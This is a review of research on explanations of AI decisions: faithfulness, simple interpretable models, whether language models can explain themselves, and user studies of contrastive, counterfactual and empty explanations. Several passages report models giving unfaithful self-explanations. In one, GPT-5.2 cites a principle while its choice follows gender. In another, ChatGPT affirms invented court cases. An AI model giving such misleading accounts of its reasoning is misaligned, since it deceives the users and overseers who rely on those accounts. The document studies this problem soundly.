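Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers can't measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because anyone able to tell whether it was accurate would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also can't measure faithfulness by whether users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their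 decisions would improve, even though the highlights never showed what had influenced the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two.

Any explanation simple enough to read will be inaccurate for some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to identify the tasks and inputs for which a method is faithful enough to use.

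### Omissions that mislead

Not all omissions are harmless. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) describe a woman who earns €50,000 and whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000. This is true, but it omits that she would also have got it on her actual income if she had been a man.

Suppose the bank's model approves only adults, and requires men to earn at least €50,000 and women at least €100,000. The bank tells a woman it rejected that she needed to earn €100,000. This explanation leaves out the age rule, which does no harm because she knows she is an adult. It also leaves out her sex, so she will probably conclude that everyone needs €100,000. The explanation gives a real cause and contains no false statement, but it leads her to a false belief about the model and hides a reason to complain.

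Other omissions make people believe in a cause that did not affect the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also by Jacovi and Goldberg, gives an invented example in which a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A program labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. If the review said "Hawaii" instead, the label would be positive. But the program highlights "disappointed", because it has learned to imitate the words people choose when they justify a label. The reader concludes that the program made an understandable mistake about "disappointed" and never learns of its prejudice against "Iran".

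The bank's explanation is incomplete, and a second sentence would fix it. The highlighted word is the wrong cause, so more detail about how the program treats "disappointed" would only make the explanation more misleading.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to avoid the problem by using models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules. She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be identical to the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

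An explanation can agree almost perfectly with a model's predictions and still give the wrong causes. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from a person's age and criminal record. In American data both are correlated with race, so a simple rule based on race could imitate the model fairly well. The explanation "The model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would then fit many of the predictions, but it would be false because the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest. ProPublica fitted a simpler model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too, which may not be true.

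Explanations can also be too vague to be wrong. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical, so the map for "husky" shows which parts of the photograph the network used but not why those parts led to that label.

Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income, though many people assume otherwise. For example, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

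This is a strong argument against using a complicated model where a simple one will do, but her claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes too far. It applies to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement about one decision can leave out most of the model and still be true, and anyone with access to the bank's model could check the €100,000 figure by running it.

Simple models don't remove the need for selection either. Miller's arthropod table is fully visible, but someone still has to choose which of a bee's five features to mention. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers should test claims that a model is inherently interpretable. Some researchers had regarded attention, the weights a network gives to different words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

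### Pleasing users and giving them a coherent picture

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the model as its format allows, and persuasive if it is made less faithful to suit the user. By this definition, even shortening an explanation counts as persuasion.

People find explanations easier to trust and understand when the explanations match what they already expect. Herman therefore warns that if researchers judge methods by people's reactions, a method can score higher because its explanations are closer to users' mistaken beliefs. Journals tend to publish the methods that score well, and other researchers copy them, so the field could drift away from faithful explanations without anyone intending it.

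Herman's warning applies to part of what Miller and colleagues asked for in 2017, because their survey gave credit for any evaluation based on human behaviour. It applies most strongly to studies that ask people whether they like or trust an explanation. It applies less to studies that ask people to predict the model's next output, because a prediction based on a mistaken belief will often be wrong. Herman's position paper doesn't test how large the effect is.

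Herman's main remedy has two steps. Researchers first build the most accurate explanation that the format allows, and evaluate it without asking people. They then adapt it to the user. For example, they might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and cut it to 10. This lets them compare both trees with the model and see how much accuracy was lost in the cut. They can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether the lost branches were trivial or contained the rule about women.

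Jacovi and colleagues, who judge an explanation by the user's mental model, are more permissive. They require only that the mental model be coherent, meaning that a reasonable search finds no further observation of the system that contradicts it. Faithfulness is one way to achieve this. They point out that people accept each other's explanations without any guarantee of correctness. If the user does find a contradiction, they can revise the mental model and test it again.

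Whether this works depends on which cases the user sees. The woman who believes that everyone needs €100,000 will find no contradiction if she compares herself only with other women, but she will find one if she meets a man who got a loan on €50,000. Coherence is therefore a reasonable standard for someone who sees many varied outputs, such as a person who uses the system every day, but a poor one for an applicant who sees one decision a year, especially if the bank controls what else she can find out.

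### Faithful in the sense that people read into it

The film review shows how an explanation can meet a technical definition of faithfulness and still mislead. In that example, a selector picks out some words, and a predictor then labels the review from those words alone. Researchers had called such highlights faithful because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector processes the whole review. It can choose a label based on "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, because it has learned that this word leads the predictor to the same label.

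*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* also reports evidence that highlights carry hidden information. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess a model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69% of the time with one method and 54% with another. They accept that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions, only that nothing prevented them from doing so.

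They conclude that an explanation should be faithful to the model in the way people will understand it. Someone who sees highlighted words may take them as a summary that the model based its decision on, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. The designer has to work out which interpretation is likely and build the system so that this interpretation is correct.

Their own method aims at the second reading. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then highlights some of the words, and the software verifies that they support the label by checking that the predictor assigns the same label when it is given only those words.

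This is an improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily expose the prejudice about Iran. The predictor might label the word "disappointed" negative on its own, so the highlight would pass the check even though "Iran" had determined the label of the full review. To rule this out, the software would also have to change the words outside the highlight and check whether the label stayed the same.

### Whether language models can explain themselves

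Language models sharpen the conflict because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers, called self-explanations, on request. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these aren't explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software runs the model again to produce more text. The model has no description of its weights, its training data or the calculations behind the first answer, so in Sarkar's view its reply can't report them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in the same prompt makes no difference. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, derive their scores from the model's behaviour.

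Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He recounts how lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. This shows how readily people believe a model's statements about its own output, though the lawyers had asked whether the cases existed, not how ChatGPT had produced them.

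He accepts that human explanations are useful even though they rarely describe how the brain works, and that a model's reply can help users think critically about an answer. He suggests that software should introduce such replies with a disclaimer that the model can't explain its own behaviour.

The argument establishes that nothing guarantees a self-explanation's accuracy, but self-explanations could still contain information about the model. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so an association between age and heart disease could influence both. Within a conversation, a typical language model also draws on internal values computed for the earlier text. Experiments would have to test whether any of this makes its explanations more accurate.

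### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs. The study used seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a yes-or-no question.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
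2. The researchers choose a second record from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the second question. It does this once with the explanation and once without.
4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers check the predictions.

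They then calculate the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which is a third of the possible improvement. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged across models, the gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

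They also counted highly misleading explanations, which led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For ten of the models, these made up 5.8% to 15.1% of the total, with the highest rates for very small models. One came from GPT-5.2, which was given a dilemma where a self-driving car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. The model chose to keep going, saying it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have determined the model's choices, and the explanation never mentioned gender.

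That example suggests a hidden bias, but it may not be typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled more often if the two records differed in education or occupation. A difference in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant features.

An explanation could also help a predictor merely by giving a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

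| Family of models | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's argument. But the results also largely support Sarkar, because an outside model given only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what made these explanations useful was therefore reasoning that any good model might have offered for the same answer.

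Because the paired records differ in so few features, the test would also often expose an explanation that cited race when the model had used only the criminal record. But it measures only whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour, which is closer to measuring coherence than to checking whether the explanation describes the model's internal calculations. It also gives an average, so it can't show that a particular explanation is safe to rely on. Newer models have replaced those tested, but their explanations may not be more faithful, since faithfulness didn't clearly improve with size among the proprietary models.

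### People as predictors

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. In larger tests of the same kind, explanations raised the accuracy of language-model predictors by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points.

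Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people, but with so few participants, a two-point rise could easily be chance. People also became much more confident in predictions that were hardly any better, which is more worrying. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

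Language models can also be unreliable predictors because they solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the names of the categories, and explanations changed few of their predictions. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation simply revealed which name belonged to which label.

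Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy that predictors reach without an explanation. Their measure would still understate how informative explanations are if the predictor ignored them, and would overstate the explanations' value to users if the predictor processed them more thoroughly than people do.

### Tests that fit language models badly

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially actionable. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, most of which change the input and observe the output, are poorly suited to language models. These tests rest on three assumptions identified by Jacovi and Goldberg.

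| Assumption | Test based on it | Problem with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Check that a method explains such models alike | One model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs |
| A model that decides similar cases alike does so for similar reasons | Change the input slightly and check that the explanation stays the same | Removing a comma can change the answer |
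| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Delete the words marked as important and check that the output changes | The model may answer from what it learned in training and ignore the input |

The first two problems are serious because a change that was random or due to punctuation may count against the explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness would have limited even a perfect predictor in their tests to a gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model and 91.0% for a Gemma model. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

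The third problem is a weaker objection. Some models keep giving a review the same label after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if the explanation had attributed the label to those words, it was wrong and the test correctly detected the error. Their worry about unnatural edits is more convincing, since a model may refuse to answer when given a mutilated text. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using real records.

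Training models to explain themselves faithfully is also difficult. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that there is no fixed set of correct explanations to learn from, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's decisions, which change during training. Models trained on examples had trouble describing even the influences they had correctly identified.

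Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate actionability as well, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. They insist that actionability complements faithfulness and can't replace it, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let her decide.

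These two recommendations are compatible if the software makes clear whether its text is about the patient or about why the model chose a diagnosis. An argument about the patient can be sound even if it played no part in the model's answer, and a doctor can check its claims against the patient's records. Only a claim about why the model chose a diagnosis has to be faithful to the model, and the doctor usually has no way to check it.

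### Explanations that are selective and faithful

A short explanation can be faithful if every cause it cites affected the output and its omissions don't mislead the reader about cases that matter to her. An engineer can test the first condition by changing each cited feature and rerunning the model. The applicant's income passes this test, but race fails it in Rudin's example because changing a person's recorded race would not change the prediction.

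The second condition concerns the reader as well as the model. The bank could show people its explanation, ask them to predict the model's other decisions, and check their predictions. Most would wrongly predict that a man earning €50,000 would also be refused, which would show that the explanation had left out too much. GPT-5.2's stated principle fails in the same way, since anyone who believed it would expect the car to keep going in both versions of the dilemma.

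The choice of test cases matters because readers don't always know what to ask about. Asher and colleagues require an explanation to resolve whatever puzzled the person who asked for it, and also to reveal any bias that might be unfair to her. The applicant wanted to know why she didn't get the loan, and the figure of €100,000 answers that. A faithful letter would also say that a man would have needed only €50,000. A bank that wants to hide a bias has a reason to leave that out, so someone other than the bank should choose the test cases.

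## User studies of explanations designed on these principles

An explanation can be faithful and well chosen and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers test whether it helps through user studies, and the results depend a good deal on what they measure.

### Five measures that can disagree

Suppose an app recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes and explains each recommendation. A user study could measure any of the following.

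| Measure | What participants do | Why a good result may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | They may like the wording |
| Trust | Rate how far they would rely on the app | The app may not deserve it |
| Prediction | Say what the app will recommend | The explanation may give the answer away |
| Decision accuracy | Choose doses with the app's help | They may copy the recommendation |
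| Later skill | Choose doses without the app | They may have improved through practice alone |

The choice of task can change which type of explanation people trust more. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a study in which people trusted rule-based explanations more than example-based ones when making decisions, but trusted example-based ones more when doing a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real one.

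Decision accuracy is especially easy to misread. If people choose correctly 30% of the time on their own and the app is right 71% of the time, people who copy every recommendation more than double their accuracy without learning anything.

### Using a predicted mistake as the foil

Those figures come from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose which of seven exercises would best suit an invented person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training, so the explanation compares the two.

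The software doesn't ask participants for a foil. It predicts one from the choices of earlier participants.

1. **Choose the recommendation.** The software scores each exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person, and adds up the results with a weight for each. It learned these weights from an expert's rankings.
2. **Predict the human choice.** It scores the exercises again with weights learned from people who had chosen without help. The foil is the exercise with the highest score, leaving out the recommendation.
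3. **Compare the two.** Using the expert's weights, it subtracts the foil's score from the recommendation's on each point. For Natalie, pilates is better for flexibility and resistance training for muscle. Points on which the two are equal drop out.
4. **Put the difference into words.** GPT-4 writes the explanation and adds background facts, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the help given to their group, and a final five alone to measure their skill. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and they made it wrong on four of the 14 questions.

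| Group | Correct on the last five questions | Accepted wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation, with reasons for the recommendation only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People given the predicted foil learned more than people given ordinary explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or 0.4 of a correct answer on a five-question test. While the AI was helping, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the other group, an effect of −0.15 (−0.39 to 0.10). Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gained skill without losing accuracy, but it is safer to say that the study did not detect a loss, because the interval includes one about as large as the gain.

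The gain over having no AI was larger, at 0.65, but this comparison slightly favors the groups with AI. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, and they describe applying this rule only to those groups.

The results support the theory of foils less clearly. If contrast works by addressing what a person had in mind, the person's own choice should be the ideal foil. But the group whose explanations used that foil did not learn significantly more than the group with ordinary explanations, perhaps because they also got an ordinary explanation whenever they had already agreed with the AI. The advantage of the predicted foil over a random one was also uncertain (p = 0.09), although a random exercise from this list usually suited the person in some way. The predicted foil was always a wrong answer, shown on screen as many people's choice, so participants may simply have learned which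 popular answers to avoid.

Contrastive explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. On the four questions where it was wrong, people with AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Participants were comparing two wrong options on these questions, the AI's suggestion and the foil, and the suggestion was a common human mistake. The explanations were also unfaithful here, because the software took the suggestion from its model of human choices but explained it with the expert's weights.

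Participants' impressions were a poor guide to these results. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned, and people who felt more connected to the AI accepted slightly more of its wrong advice. Participants who had to answer first felt less competent and less free than those given a predicted foil, which is a drawback of asking users for the foil. These findings come from one task, with online participants tested immediately after practising.

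### Counterfactuals, causes, rules and examples

Earlier studies had found smaller benefits or none. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the drink-driving limit. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's decisions in 40 cases with feedback, then in 40 new ones without feedback or explanations. They were split into three groups, which differed only in what they read after each of the first 40 cases.

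| Group | Example | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had drunk 3 units instead of 5, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 5 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The satisfaction and trust scores are sums of eight ratings from 1 to 5. Guessing would give about 50% correct predictions.

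The only significant difference in accuracy was between counterfactuals and bare descriptions, with counterfactuals leading to about two more correct answers in 40. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, though their predictions were not significantly more accurate. Causal explanations scored slightly, but not significantly, below descriptions on both satisfaction and trust.

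The two explanations differ in information as well as form. People learn from the counterfactual that 3 units would have been under the limit, which shows them something about where the boundary lies. The causal explanation, "Because he drank 5 units", adds almost nothing to the data already on the screen. A causal explanation that included the app's rule might have done better.

Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features, which have a few distinct values, with continuous ones, which vary by degree. Predictions about gender and stomach fullness improved between the two halves of the experiment, but those about units, weight and drinking time did not. This happened whichever explanation people had read, so the improvement probably came from practice. The number of values may matter more than their type, since drinking time had 60 values in the materials and gender had only two.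 Counterfactual methods generally treat the two kinds of feature alike. If a loan depends on a credit score, people may learn more easily from a counterfactual that changes the score "from bad to good" than from one that changes it "from 3.4 to 4.6".

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of contrastive explanation for simulated insulin advice. A rule-based explanation gives a condition that separates the recommended dose from the alternative, while an example-based one uses a similar case. The review *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists 90 participants for this study, with education ranging from lower vocational to university.

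According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the results, rules helped people identify the factor that decided the advice and made them feel they understood the system better. But neither rules nor examples improved people's predictions of the system's advice, compared with no explanation. People also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

Examples also had mixed results in a much larger study by Carrie Cai and others, which Delaney and colleagues describe. The 1,150 participants drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed to recognise an avocado, seeing other people's drawings of avocados improved participants' understanding of the system, but seeing drawings of things it had confused with avocados, such as pears, did not. Participants could see examples from three other categories at once, which may have made the contrast less clear.

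### How people edit a misclassified image

In all these studies, people judged or used explanations that researchers had prepared. Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They used 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, and told 42 computer science students what the errors were, such as a 5 classified as a 3. The students then added or erased pixels to help the network classify the digits correctly. The researchers also ran four counterfactual methods on the same images, including those of Wachter and colleagues and of Dhurandhar and colleagues.

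Three of the four methods made much smaller changes than people did. Even the half of the students told to make the smallest possible changes changed more than those methods. People's versions also looked more like typical examples of the right digit. The network's average confidence in the intended label was 0.94 for people's versions, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the four methods. A pilot with five people used quick sketches, including one of a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom. People drew rotor blades on it, while the methods altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

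For each image, the researchers averaged everyone's edits into one picture before comparing it with the methods' output. The finding about the size of the edits is sound, because averaging cannot exaggerate their size on the distance measures the researchers used. But an average of 42 drawings of a 5 may look more typical than most of the individual drawings, so the finding about typical examples is less certain.

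The result challenges the assumption that the best counterfactual is the one nearest to the original. People seem to count meaningful parts, such as a rotor, rather than pixels. However, the students' task was to get the label corrected, not to explain the mistake to someone. Nobody has tested whether their images would help another person understand the network.

### Preferences in a smart home

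Smart homes often run on rules such as "if it is after 5 p.m., turn on the lamp". Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built software that explains such systems with counterfactuals. It looks for sets of changes that would have produced the outcome the user expected, and discards those the user can't control if there are alternatives. It ranks the rest by how few changes they contain, how recent and unusual the events were, and how much else in the home would change. Several of these criteria draw on Miller's review and related psychological research.

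In the worked example, Alice finds the lamp on in a room she wants to keep dark. The software displays the explanation "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." This is poor advice for somebody who wants to stay in the room. It is also false under the example's rules. The rule that turns the lamp off in an empty room has priority 3, and two active rules that turn it on have priorities 2 and 4, so one of them outranks it whether higher or lower numbers take precedence.

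For the evaluation, the researchers recruited 17 people through personal contacts. Participants saw six confusing scenes, such as a speaker that stayed on, and ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. They preferred neither type of explanation overall, and usually ranked having no explanation last. They preferred causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system was doing. On a 5-point scale, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) but the content of the two types about the same (3.53 and 3.65).

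These preferences are plausible and fit the idea that the right explanation depends on the user's purpose. But the study had too few participants to give more than a rough indication, and it did not test whether anyone understood the rules better or could get the speaker to stop. The researchers also told participants beforehand that every explanation was correct, which removed a reason for doubt that real users have.

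### Explanations with no information

Ratings are hard to interpret partly because people may be satisfied merely to receive a reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied this by having someone ask to go first at a photocopier. Some requests came without a reason and others with a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The rest came with an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. Langer and colleagues called such reasons placebic, after the placebo pill. Silicon Canals gives the results for the 120 people they approached:

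| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (fewer pages than the other person had) | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour (more pages) | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked only for small favours, and the groups averaged only 20 people. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, compliance depended on the kind of reason people heard, so they were paying some attention to its content. Popular accounts often take the original result to mean that the word "because" is persuasive in itself. A marketing professor offers this as advice in a news story quoted by *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post critical of such readings.

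In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a nutrition app. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that these raised trust about as much as real ones, though the study was small. Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger test with chess puzzles. Participants practised on up to 10 puzzles, with an AI correcting their wrong moves, and then solved up to five alone. One group received real explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received none.

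| Average score | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice puzzles | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test puzzles | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The score is 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving a puzzle in two moves scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. On the test puzzles, people who had read real explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones, but not significantly better than people who had read none. The averages exclude 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly because people didn't finish the puzzle or seemed to have solved it by trying every move.

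Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, whether they got real explanations, empty ones or none. Ratings of how much the AI had explained did not differ significantly either. The paper's abstract says that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality, but Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that their data did not support this. They suspect that reading the messages annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. With about 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

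The chess study still shows why satisfaction ratings are not enough to judge an explanation. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have found no difference between "this forks the king and rook" and a sentence with no content. Studies that compare a new explanation with no explanation have a similar weakness, since any benefit might come simply from receiving a message. An empty explanation of similar length is a better control, like the placebo in a drug trial. Neither the smart-home study nor Winikoff's study of belief-desire explanations, which relied mainly on ratings of trust, had such a control.

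Satisfaction ratings are useful because people may abandon a system that irritates them, even if they would have learned a lot from it. A study can therefore report satisfaction, as long as it measures understanding separately.

### How people reason with feature scores

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied where people go wrong with the feature scores that Miller and others had criticised. Test results show only whether people understood an explanation, so the researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Some students saw signed scores, which show how strongly each feature counted towards either label. Others saw unsigned scores, which show only the strength of features that supported the AI's answer.

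Rawshan and colleagues turned the students' strategies into a computer model called CoAX. In most versions, the simulated person recalls earlier cases and gives more weight to similar or recent ones. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The simulated person chooses each label with a probability equal to that label's share of the total weight. The versions differ in which features the person compares and how they use the scores. The researchers then tested 335 people online, using three datasets with five features each, and found the version that best matched each person's answers.

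People who saw unsigned scores used them in several ways:

| Strategy | Share of test sessions, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Guess which label each feature favours, then add up the scores | 37–39% |
| Ignore the scores and use features that seemed to matter before | 22–35% |
| Recall cases with similar values for the highest-scoring features | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores alone, ignoring the features' values | 3–7% |

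The last strategy is a misreading. One student assigned a wine to one type whenever "Vinegar Taint" had a higher score than alcohol, without looking at how much of either the wine contained.

When participants could see signed scores, everyone whose answers fitted a strategy added up the scores, and their predictions were the most accurate. This accuracy is weak evidence of understanding, because SHAP scores are designed to add up to the model's output, so anyone who can compare the total length of two sets of bars can work out the AI's answer. The tests without scores are more informative. People who had practised with either kind of score generally did better on these tests than people who had never seen any, so feature scores did teach them something about the model, though the size of the advantage varied between datasets.

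The researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, a third of those who took it, so misreadings are probably more common among ordinary users. The strategies are also inferences from people's answers. CoAX fitted those answers better than three standard machine-learning models on one measure. On another measure, which penalises complicated models, a small neural network fitted better for signed scores (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better), although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best fit.

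The clearest lesson for designers is to show which label each feature supports. Signed scores do this by contrasting two labels, and people used them far more consistently than unsigned scores.

### Results for each principle

Few of these experiments isolate a single principle. Contrast has the best evidence, because Buçinca and colleagues used a large sample, compared contrastive explanations with ordinary ones and measured what people could do afterwards. Even so, contrastive rules and examples did not improve people's predictions of insulin advice. Causal explanations brought gains with the StarCraft agent, but in the drink-driving task, naming a cause did not do significantly better than a bare description. Selection improved judgements in only one of its tests, and a more attentive conversation did not significantly improve test scores. The evidence for belief-desire explanations is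 the weakest, because it concerns trust and actually supports brevity.

None of the designs reliably stopped people from accepting wrong advice, although Lai and colleagues' selective explanations made people less likely to accept it in one test. Miller concluded in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that recommending a decision and then explaining it is often the wrong design. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which people consider their own hypotheses and the software gives them evidence for and against each one.
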